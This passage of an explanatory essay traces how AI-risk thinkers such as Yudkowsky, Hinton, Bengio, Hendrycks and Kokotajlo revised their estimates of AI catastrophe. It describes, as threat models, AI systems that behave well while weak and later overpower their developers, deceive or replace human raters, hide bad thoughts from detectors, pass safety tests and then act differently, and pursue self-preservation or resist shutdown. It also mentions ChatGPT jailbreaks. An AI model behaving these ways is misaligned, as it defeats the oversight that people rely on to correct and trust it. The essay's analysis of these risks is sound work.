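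He thought AI could kill everyone even if alignment wasn't extraordinarily difficult, as long as solving it took longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and someone else using one. He compared hoping that alignment would be easy to hoping that a new program would have no bugs. He also expected people to behave badly under pressure. For example, a company might catch its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans stopped appearing, and carry on.

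Carlsmith thought the head of an AI company who saw such a plan would react much more strongly than that. He also expected researchers to have years of experience with somewhat weaker systems and to learn from using them in limited ways. He thought there was some chance that AI systems would simply do what people train them to do.

Soares thought a trillion-dollar disaster that left humanity in control was unlikely, because few AI systems would be powerful enough to cause that much damage but too weak to take over. He also doubted that people would learn from one. COVID had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, he wrote, and he would bet that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, though he pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked strong reactions. He imagined an AI that killed 50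 million people before anyone could stop it, and thought governments might then ban the research and threaten to bomb countries that continued. Soares accepted that a disaster like this might be enough to make governments act, but thought an AI was very unlikely to do that much harm without doing more.

In his replies, Carlsmith said he had been considering raising his probability that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of control, because the same conditions would probably produce both. By the following spring he had raised his overall estimate. Discussions like this one may have contributed, although he never explained the revision step by step.

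### Why well-behaved assistants did not reassure them

Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to do much harm and hope that its good behaviour continues when it is stronger, because they can't let a dangerous AI kill people and then correct it. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky gave this as one of the main sources of danger.

He expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. Training can correct a system's false belief about physics because the belief makes some of its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal if the system still gives the right answer on every test. The system could therefore keep getting better at science and engineering without its goals improving.

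*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a simpler companion to Yudkowsky's list, begins with the claim that AI able to do science will vastly outperform people immediately or very soon. Human brains can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for it, so an AI's abilities might also extend far beyond the tasks in its training. Safety tests on those tasks would then be a poor guide to what it could do.

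More capable systems also have more options. GPT-4 never had a realistic chance of overpowering its developers, so nobody could find out what it would do if it had one. Yudkowsky thought some problems might first appear when an AI realized it could overpower its developers. Researchers could try to create similar situations with weaker systems, but he expected that training those systems not to behave badly would produce only superficial fixes, which would fail in a much more intelligent system.

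Yudkowsky had a separate objection to human feedback, the basis of RLHF. The people who rate an AI's answers make mistakes, often systematic ones. If they tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn this preference too. It can predict exactly what people will approve of without sharing the values behind their approval. In a chatbot, this might lead to some bluffing. Yudkowsky thought a far more powerful system that tried to get the highest possible ratings would end up killing the raters, because it could also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing them.

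Behavioural tests would also be least reliable for a scheming AI, the case that worried Yudkowsky most. Looking inside the network might help, but if developers train a system to avoid thoughts their detector flags, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

A made-up calculation shows how little a well-behaved chatbot should change the mind of someone who accepts all this. Suppose they are 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) that current methods are unsound and will lead to catastrophe. They think sound methods would certainly produce a polite chatbot, and unsound ones would do so 95% of the time. When the chatbot turns out to be polite, their odds fall to about 18 to 1, which is still roughly 95%. Someone else who also starts at 95%, but thinks unsound methods have only a 20% chance of producing a polite chatbot, would be much more surprised, and their odds would fall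 to 3.8 to 1, or 79%.

GPT-4's abilities didn't have to raise Yudkowsky's estimate either. In the 2022 list he compared AI researchers to young engineers who lose their optimism once a project turns out to be hard. He told readers who could foresee this to become pessimistic immediately, since everyone might be dead before they could learn from experience. Carlsmith used the same principle a year later to explain why his 5% had been too low.

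### Whether any evidence could change their minds

Yudkowsky expects that an AI will behave well while it is weak, if it has a reason to, and will kill everyone once it can. Because good behaviour fits this prediction and bad behaviour seems to confirm it, critics have complained that nobody can test it. Barnett and his two co-authors make this complaint in the title of their 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

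Yudkowsky would agree that nobody can safely run the decisive test, but that doesn't make the danger smaller. In his view, the lack of a safe test is most of what makes the problem so dangerous. He thought that if researchers could destroy the world, go back four years and try again, they would work out how to build AI safely within a century.

A reader of the exchange between Soares and Carlsmith found many of the worries plausible, but saw no decisive argument that training would almost always give powerful AI systems dangerous goals. Since researchers were still confused about the basic concepts and had never built such systems, the reader couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% sure. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's confidence. If small systems are a poor guide to large ones, they are weak evidence that large ones will be dangerous as well as weak evidence that they will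 be safe, so he needs other arguments to conclude that catastrophe is almost certain.

Yudkowsky's other arguments include claims that a discovery could refute. He wrote that nobody knows how to give a neural network a particular goal, or how to check that it has one except by watching what it does. A reliable way to do either would seriously weaken his case. He also claimed that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop other people building a dangerous one. A single convincing example would refute this. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent design for an agent that lets people switch it off but doesn't try to get itself switched off, though somebody else might find one.

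In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares also predicted that really good computer programming and theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth" from full human-level AI. When Carlsmith questioned him, he admitted to exaggerating slightly, but he still thought that some kinds of theorem proving would come just before the end. AI systems have since become very good at both, so people can begin to check this prediction. If it is wrong, that would be a mistake about timelines and would not show that alignment is easy.

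None of these tests is about how politely a chatbot behaves, but Carlsmith's rule about averaging over future estimates does require some response to good behaviour. If a threatening chatbot would make Yudkowsky more worried, a pleasant one should make him less worried. But someone who is already above 95% has little room to become more worried, so the matching decrease can be tiny. Yudkowsky can therefore follow the rule and still barely react to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's behaviour can't show whether he should have been above 95% to begin with.

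### Less hope for research, a little more for treaties

Soares had also revised his estimate before ChatGPT, more because of people and politics than because of what AI systems could do. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, he gave people only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico, his probability of success rose to at least 10% for a while, because the participants seemed cooperative and some important people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered it again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought. This history comes from the colleague who explained the "death with dignity" post, and it doesn't include exact dates or numbers for the later changes.

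MIRI's own research also went badly. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI recalled in a later account of its strategy. Language models had become capable sooner than Yudkowsky expected, but he didn't think this made alignment much easier, as the argument with Barnett showed.

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the public's reaction gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard AI might cause human extinction, they tended to answer that maybe nobody should build it. He considered this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. His overall expectation evidently didn't change, since the addendum about everyone dying came two days after the article.

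MIRI (2024) reported in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. It had made public communication and policy its top priority, though it continued to support some technical research.

The newsletter gave no probabilities for either change, and the two could easily cancel out. Suppose someone gave humanity a 3% chance of surviving through alignment research and a separate 1% chance of surviving through a treaty. If they later swapped those numbers, their estimate of catastrophe would stay at 96%, even though they had changed their mind about what to work on.

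Yudkowsky and Soares repeated their warning in a September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That February, MIRI had published on its website *The Problem*, a shorter introduction that it wrote independently of the book. *The Problem* argued that recent progress seemed to have brought AI companies within reach of their goal, a system that can do anything a human can. When it discussed its fundraiser after the book came out, MIRI (2025) said it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, and cited the book and its publicity as some evidence that it could.

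The book's title, like the TIME article, predicts catastrophe only if someone builds superintelligent AI. A treaty that kept anyone from building it would save everyone without proving Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. Someone who fully accepted the title could still have a p(doom) of 50% if they thought governments had an even chance of stopping superintelligent AI from being built.

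## Hinton and Bengio: alarmed by the pace of progress

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were developing AI while Yudkowsky and Soares were warning that it could cause a catastrophe. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind ChatGPT. Both became publicly alarmed in 2023 and gave probabilities of catastrophe. Neither seems to have published one before that year, so their first numbers can't be used to measure how much their estimates had risen. They said much more about how their timelines had changed.

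### Hinton's shorter timelines

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after more than ten years, so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. According to DW, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but that he obviously no longer thought so. He also worried about risks that don't require such machines: convincing fakes, lost jobs and people using AI to do harm.

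Hinton was more specific about his new timelines in an earlier interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now he thought it might take 20 years or less. When the interviewer asked whether five years was a silly guess, Hinton said he wouldn't completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

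His two descriptions of his old view don't quite match, since one range starts at 20 years and the other at 30. He gave both from memory, but a ten-year error wouldn't reverse the direction of the change.

### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton also had a technical reason to expect that AI would not stay at the human level for long. A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, so developers can put identical copies of a network on thousands of computers and give each copy different data. Each copy computes changes to its weights. The computers then apply the combined changes to every copy, so each one learns from the data given to all of them. Developers already train large networks this way.

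People can't copy what they learn directly from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring and a change that helps one would be meaningless in another. They have to put what they know into words. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, credits Hinton with explaining this clearly in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, and gives the speed of spoken language as 39 bits per second. At that speed, passing on a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years.

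Copying also protects a network from the loss of any one machine. In a 2023 talk reported by MIT Sloan, Hinton said that people had worked out how to build immortal beings, because a digital intelligence can restart on new hardware when the old hardware dies. Bengio added that machines can draw on more energy. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses about a million watts.

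If Hinton is right about copying, a machine that learns as well as a person will soon know far more than any person. His argument doesn't show when anyone will build such a machine, or that it would want to hurt people. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept the argument and welcome the machine, since a system that pooled the experience of a million copies might be an excellent doctor.

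### Hinton's numbers in order

Hinton has given most of his probabilities in talks and interviews, and the event or the period often changed from one to the next.

| Date | Probability | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10% | A catastrophic outcome for humanity |
| June 2024 | More than 50% | The existential threat, in his own view |
| June 2024 | 10–20% | The same threat, allowing for other people's opinions |
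| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems taking over |
| September 2026 | 10% | Human extinction, discussed alongside a ten-year warning |
| October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction in the coming decades |

Hinton's best-known change came in December 2024, when an interviewer on BBC Radio 4 asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe. "Not really, 10% to 20%," Hinton said. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was guest-editing the programme, told him his estimate was going up, and Hinton answered, "If anything." The blog post *AI vs hoomans🍌* (2024) reproduces the exchange from the Guardian, which reported that Hinton had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

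Hinton had given 10–20% six months earlier, so the number was new only compared with 2023. He was also now estimating the chance of extinction, a narrower event than catastrophe. Taken literally, a higher probability for a narrower event would mean he had become much more worried. But his "not really" suggests he wasn't choosing his terms that carefully, and in 2025 he told an interviewer that the 10–20% was "just a wild guess", according to TechSpot.

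In September 2026 Hinton largely agreed with an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. He said that 10% seemed a reasonable guess, that nobody really knows how to make such a guess, and that 1% would be silly, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of his BBC interview. The number looked slightly lower than the 10–20% he gave in December 2024, but that estimate covered the years up to 2054. If his 10% now covered only the years up to 2036, it was more alarming, because he expected much of the danger sooner.

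He might have done so because he came to expect the danger sooner. In the same interview, he said he once expected it in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less.

Five weeks later Hinton was back to 10–20% over the coming decades. By then Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had attacked his estimate. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported Huang's complaint that predictions of AI doom "are hurtful". Huang also objected that Hinton's number didn't come from science or research and wasn't scientific just because a scientist said it. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

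Huang is right that there is no calculation behind the number, and Hinton had said much the same himself. This is a good reason not to treat a move from 10% to 20% as a measurement, but the risk may still be large even if nobody can calculate it.

### His own view and the one that allows for his colleagues

In June 2024, at a talk for METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Hinton said he thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely. He said he didn't usually give that number because other people thought the risk was lower, and that 10–20% was plausible once he took account of the views of everyone he knew.

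The first answer comes from Hinton's own reasoning. The second treats his colleagues' opinions as further evidence. Suppose his own reasoning gives 55%, and three colleagues he trusts as much as himself each say 5%. If he gives all four opinions equal weight, he gets

(55% + 5% + 5% + 5%) / 4 = 17.5%.

He could tell one interviewer 55% and the next 17.5% without having learned anything in between, and anyone comparing the two interviews would think he had become much less worried. An apparent increase can also be misleading. The "kinda 50-50" on PauseAI's list is close to his personal view, so it may not reflect an increase from 10%.

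Hinton's adjusted estimate can also change while his own reasoning stays the same. If the three colleagues went from 5% to 15%, the average would rise to 25%.

Hinton has good reason to make the adjustment. If equally capable people draw very different conclusions from the same evidence, some of them must be mistaken, and he can't assume he isn't one of them. Bengio recommended something similar in his essay on changing his mind. He thought humility meant combining all the views that fit the facts and logic, including those a person disagrees with.

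But the average depends on whose opinions someone includes and whether they know what those people think. Hinton's circle may not be typical, and he seems to have got at least one opinion wrong. In the same talk, he put Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, corrects him and calls that much certainty insane. Averaging also becomes less informative if everyone does it before giving an estimate, because each person then averages numbers that are already averages, and a well-founded minority opinion can disappear.

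It isn't clear that Hinton meant to make this kind of adjustment, either. His colleagues' disagreement may have made him less confident, in which case 10–20% was his considered belief. Or he may still have believed the probability was more than 50% and preferred to give the public a number his colleagues would accept. His later comment about the car fits the second reading fairly well, because he treats the number there mainly as a way to make people take the danger seriously.

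The book's website quotes only Hinton's "more than 50 percent", which it labels a personal estimate, while news reports usually quote the 10–20%. A reader who sees both without the explanation could easily think he had changed his mind.

### How Bengio changed his mind

For years, Bengio had understood the argument for worrying about misaligned AI but hadn't applied it to his own work. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of advanced AI, but he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to enjoy many benefits before the danger became relevant.

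When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. He hadn't expected a machine to master language so soon. ChatGPT still seemed weak at slow, deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks, but GPT-4 was visibly better at it. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and more or better data, rather than a new design. Bengio had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He concluded with 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

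Bengio had given nearly the same answer in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023), published on 24 June. The FAQ says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his estimated timeline from 20–100 years to 5–20. But there he gave the new range 95% confidence and applied it to superhuman intelligence, not human-level AI. His use of the same range for both suggests that it was approximate, or that he expected superhuman intelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, as Hinton's argument about copying implies.

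Bengio wrote that he found it hard to change his mind. He had built his career and identity around the idea that his research was good for humanity, and it was painful to think it might help cause something terrible. He thought this pain leads people to dismiss the danger or look for comforting arguments, and that he had once ignored the danger himself. He also thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. In May 2023 a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told anyone that, only that the situation was emotionally challenging.

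Bengio didn't want either side to be too certain. He recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He considered it conservative to play this down, while Szilard considered it conservative to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions. Bengio wanted scientists to avoid claims they couldn't support, but he thought people making decisions should act more like Szilard.

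### Where Bengio's 20% came from

Bengio's estimate comes from a July 2023 interview with ABC News in Australia, in which he said he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His FAQ, published three weeks earlier, shows how he was thinking about such an estimate. He asked experts to put probabilities on four claims, each of which assumes that governments make no relevant changes to regulation:

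- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, someone deliberately gives one a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone gives one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

He then combined them:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

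The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. The whole product is the risk of catastrophe when nobody prepares in time.

Bengio left readers to fill in the values, but he gave ABC some similar ones. He put the chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%. Multiplying two factors of exactly 50% gives 25%. An 80% chance that defences fail would lower this to 20%, though this is a guess at how he reached that figure.

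Bengio's 50% estimate for human-level AI is easy to mistake for his p(doom). If he was using "catastrophic" as he did in the FAQ, his 20% covers severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as extinction.

Under his formula, shorter timelines alone could have raised his estimate from almost nothing to 20%. When he expected superhuman AI to take 20 to 100 years, he must have given claim A a probability close to zero, because it has a ten-year limit. The total would then have been close to zero too, whatever he thought about misuse, alignment or defences.

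His formula also depends heavily on how many people have access to the technology. Bengio wrote that cutting that number by a factor of a thousand would cut the overall risk by almost as much. For example, if each person in a large group decides independently, and there is a 50% chance that at least one of them misuses AI, giving access to only one in a thousand of them would lower that chance to about 0.07%. A government that restricted access this much would change Bengio's total more than a moderate shift in his timelines would. The calculation assumes that the people who kept access would be no more dangerous than the rest.

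### Why shorter timelines weren't enough

In July 2023, Bengio told a Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match humans across a broad range of mental work (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, still didn't share their alarm. PauseAI lists him as thinking an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid strike. So a shorter timeline doesn't make someone expect a disaster unless they also think that machines smarter than people would be dangerous.

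In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, Bengio argued that human-level AI is possible because brains are biological machines, and that computers with human learning abilities would surpass people. Someone could then build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals. If those goals didn't properly include human welfare, it could do catastrophic harm. Bengio claimed only that people could build such an AI, not that they would, so his argument doesn't produce a probability.

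In the simplest case, a person who wants to kill a great many people builds a dangerous AI on purpose. Bengio thought this case alone justified a large investment in prevention. The risk would remain even if alignment were easy, because a murderer could use an obedient AI to kill.

He was also afraid of accidents. An AI asked to fix the climate might design a deadly virus because people are the main obstacle. He compared a misaligned AI to a company told to maximize profits within the law, which looks for loopholes and lobbies to change the rules. More powerful companies find more loopholes, and a very intelligent AI could be much better at this and might not need people to carry out its plans.

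Most of these arguments were years old. The new models did give Bengio one new reason for concern, because users had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within months. Pope and Belrose later cited the same kind of jailbreaking as evidence that people can control AI. But Bengio relied much more on the lack of reassuring results from many years of safety research. When he began reading that research in 2023, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His view of alignment had probably become more pessimistic, but mostly because he was studying an old problem that suddenly seemed urgent.

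Hinton's reasons have a similar structure. In the December 2024 interview he said he knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. His example was a baby controlling its mother, which he said took a lot of evolution to make possible. In September 2026 he warned that an AI might adopt subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody meant any harm. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports him saying that current systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal someone gives them. This argument about alignment would apply equally well to machines that arrived in 2070, but the pace of progress made Hinton worry about it now.

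### What they thought by 2026

Hinton was spending much of his time on governance. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, reports that in October 2026 he supported making AI companies prove their most advanced models are safe before release, as drug companies must. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. A closed briefing for US senators had made him slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who came were already more worried than most. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for an international body to contain AI.

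He expected governments to cooperate eventually, because none wants AI to replace humanity, but didn't know whether they would do so in time. Shorter timelines weaken this hope even if governments remain as willing to cooperate. In November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that he was pleased to see Anthropic warning people about its own technology.

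Bengio found new hope in his own research. In October 2025 he was still warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2025). Six months later he told 80,000 Hours that he could see a way to avoid an unintended loss of control.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop an approach he calls Scientist AI. He thinks that learning to imitate people can give today's language models human drives such as self-preservation, and that RLHF then teaches them to win approval instead of doing what people want. A Scientist AI would learn to judge how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts from things that somebody said. If thousands of people wrote that the Earth is flat, it should conclude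 that they were mistaken.

Like a weather model, such a system would make predictions without having any preference about what happens. At first, developers could use it to check whether another AI's plans were likely to cause harm. Later they could turn it into an agent by asking which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely. Bengio had spent about eight months working out mathematical conditions under which the chance of such an AI causing harm of its own accord would be vanishingly small, but he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

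Critics doubt the guarantees would hold up in practice, and the method may arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model to compete with the best would cost billions. Bengio's proofs also cover only what an AI does on its own initiative, so they can't stop someone from removing the safeguards or using a perfectly honest AI to build a dictatorship.

Bengio now thought that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because, he explained, he saw a way to prevent loss of control. The order of the two risks can therefore change without either one growing. For example, if he had put loss of control at 12% and dictatorship at 8%, and his research then reduced loss of control to 4%, dictatorship would become the more likely disaster while the total fell from 20% to 12%.

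Bengio didn't give 80,000 Hours a new estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe. He said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him, so he would have had the same reason to work on Scientist AI if his estimate had fallen from 20% to 2%.

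## Hendrycks, Kokotajlo and Ord: racing and regulation as reasons

Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Kokotajlo and Toby Ord reacted very differently to much the same events. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) had risen from about 20% to more than 80%. Kokotajlo lowered his that year, apparently from 85% to 70%, and in early 2024 Ord saw no clear reason to change his estimate of one in ten. All three paid close attention to how companies and governments behaved, as well as what the new models could do.

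### Hendrycks's jump to more than 80%

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. The If Anyone Builds It website quotes him as saying that year that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His odds of catastrophe therefore rose from about 1:4 to more than 4:1, an increase of roughly sixteenfold or more. Carlsmith's revision roughly doubled his own odds.

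Hendrycks gave the 20% figure from memory, and the quotation doesn't define doom. But only a very large error of memory would erase the increase. Even if his earlier estimate had been 40%, the odds he gave to doom would still have risen sixfold.

The economist Tyler Cowen cited Hendrycks's "more than 80%" in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023), although a widely copied online table dates the figure to December 2023. Hendrycks had therefore reached it within seven weeks of GPT-4's release. But the two years he was describing began well before ChatGPT, and he gives no reasons in the quotation, so the quotation doesn't show how much of the increase came from the new models.

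### Why competition could defeat careful developers

One of Hendrycks's main worries was that people could lose control of their future even if some developers learn to build safe AI, as he had argued that spring in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023).

Hendrycks began with the biologist Richard Lewontin's argument that natural selection happens in any population whose members differ, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and in which some kinds spread faster than others. These three conditions don't require genes. Web browsers evolved in this sense, because people abandoned Internet Explorer for browsers that worked better, and Microsoft eventually built a new one on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems will probably meet the conditions too, since companies will customize them for different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever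 succeeds.

Hendrycks expected this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break the law when doing so is useful. Over many such situations it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it.

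Hendrycks also argued that people would hand over control voluntarily. His Time essay *Survival of the Fittest* (2023) imagined a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails and suggesting purchases, then gets "promoted" as it becomes better than the employees. In the longer version in his paper, a company checks its AI's work carefully, then stops after months without finding a mistake. Later it gives the AI vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, and companies that refuse to take it fall behind.

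War could push governments the same way. Hendrycks imagined leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons but expect certain defeat if only the enemy relies on such weapons. Leaders on both sides might reasonably accept the 10% risk.

A method for aligning a single AI doesn't remove this competitive pressure, because some developers will skip the method if it makes their product slower or more expensive. It might be enough if one trustworthy company dominated the market. Hendrycks sketched such a scenario but thought it highly improbable.

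He thought competition had been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, could learn several games by playing against itself, but its decisions were much harder to understand. Language models then picked up abilities their developers hadn't expected, some of them dangerous. At each stage developers gave up some insight into their systems in return for better performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a partial counterexample, since it made chatbots both better behaved and more useful to customers.

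Evolution has also made many animals cooperate, so Hendrycks considered whether it might do the same for AI. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and people help strangers who may one day help them. But he thought an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from trading favours with us. Animals also help their relatives, but he pointed out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs. Cooperation among AI systems could make things worse for humans by uniting the systems against outsiders.

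### Whether buyers would choose ruthless AI

Cowen called Hendrycks a serious person but couldn't see why Hendrycks found his own argument so strong. Evolutionary biology and economics have many mathematical models, and Cowen wanted to see one for AI, especially from someone who announced a probability of catastrophe above 80%.

He asked for the model to include two things. The first is that people will use and recommend the AIs that please them, as they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, so AIs should evolve to please us, at least for a while. Some buyers might want a ruthless AI, but most people don't try to hire ruthless employees. The second is that people can use contracts that tie an agent's reward to its results. Economists have studied such contracts between humans in detail, and the contracts often get a fair amount of work out of an agent who would rather shirk. If AIs shirked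 completely, people might stop investing in them.

The first of these points matters most, because Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will spread. In a hypothetical market, 1% of AI systems are willing to break rules, and their numbers grow 10% faster than those of honest systems each time companies replace their software. After 48 replacements, about half of all systems are rule-breakers. If customers' distaste for rule-breaking makes the rule-breakers' numbers grow 10% slower instead, only about one system in 15,000 is a rule-breaker after 48 replacements. The population meets all three of Lewontin's conditions in both cases.

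Hendrycks doesn't seem to have replied to Cowen directly, but his paper contains part of an answer. He agreed that being useful helps an AI to spread, but added that merely seeming useful helps too. Like Yudkowsky, he worried about what an AI learns from raters who make mistakes, and thought it might learn to flatter them. Punishment has similar limits. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people behave well when they might get caught. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests and then exceeded the limits on the road, and a clever AI could similarly pass a safety test and then behave differently in use.

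This weakens Cowen's objection, because customers can only choose based on differences they notice. It also makes his contracts less effective, since paying for results works badly if the AI can fake them. But Hendrycks didn't estimate how often a deceptive system would beat an honest one, which depends on how good people become at detecting deception. He described his scenario as speculative and far from certain.

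His broad definition of selfishness also makes the conclusion sound more alarming. In the paper, an AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on it, also applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable successors. Both kinds of AI are quite likely to spread, but predicting a catastrophe requires a further argument that people won't be able to reverse the process once they dislike where it is heading. Hendrycks argued that AIs could become too deeply embedded in power grids, finance and daily life for anyone to switch them off, but that is a separate, uncertain claim.

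### Kokotajlo's 70% before and after OpenAI

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to study how AI was likely to develop, and left in April 2024. Two months later he helped organize an open letter about the industry. The New York Post (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or severely harming humanity at 70%. A reader who also knew of his criticism of OpenAI could easily conclude that what he saw there had raised his estimate.

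Kokotajlo had given the same figure a year earlier, in a 2023 comment that the If Anyone Builds It website also quotes. He called AI doom 70% likely and said that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. Another participant remembered his estimate recently being 85% and asked why it had dropped. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the 85%, and explained what had changed his mind.

Most of his reasons concerned the public and the industry. Hinton and Bengio had spoken out. The public and influential people had responded better than he expected to the open letter calling for a pause and to Yudkowsky's podcast interviews. The big AI companies were saying openly that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation, and OpenAI was giving these issues more attention internally. He also mentioned some encouraging research into what goes on inside neural networks,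 though he didn't think it came close to solving the problem.

He had been especially afraid that companies would insist AI was safe, dismiss their critics as fanatics, and keep governments persuaded until it was too late to act. By mid-2023 this seemed less likely. It was still possible that governments would pass regulations that companies would water down or politicians would abandon to keep up with China, which was the future he feared most.

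The new models themselves had hardly changed his estimate. He had always expected the largest companies to start racing eventually, and progress had closely matched a scenario he had written earlier. Like Carlsmith, he saw no need to become more worried when something he had predicted came true.

Another participant became more pessimistic after the same events. This person agreed that things were going better than their median expectation, but most of their hope had been in unusually good futures, such as AI stalling before it reached the human level, or companies and governments handling the risk with exceptional competence. Both now looked much less likely, and for this person that outweighed the good news about public opinion.

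Kokotajlo's revision is better documented than Hendrycks's because he listed his reasons at the time. Its size is less certain, since the 85% figure comes from someone else's memory and Kokotajlo said he was much less sure of his p(doom) than of his timelines.

Kokotajlo's threshold of 20% for an unreasonable estimate also provoked an argument. One reader pointed out that 20% and 70% are closer than they look, because they differ by a factor of about nine in odds, while 90% and 99% differ by a factor of 11. Kokotajlo agreed that odds were the right measure. But he thought anyone at 20% must expect things to go well by default, with a few unlikely ways to fail, whereas he expected failure by default. The reader, who was at roughly 20–30%, denied this. They too would expect doom if people made only small efforts to prevent it, but they expected larger efforts. The reader thought most of the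 remaining risk came from complex systems of many AIs and an economy that no longer needed humans. Hendrycks's main worry was similar, but his probability was about three times as high.

### His view of OpenAI and his timelines

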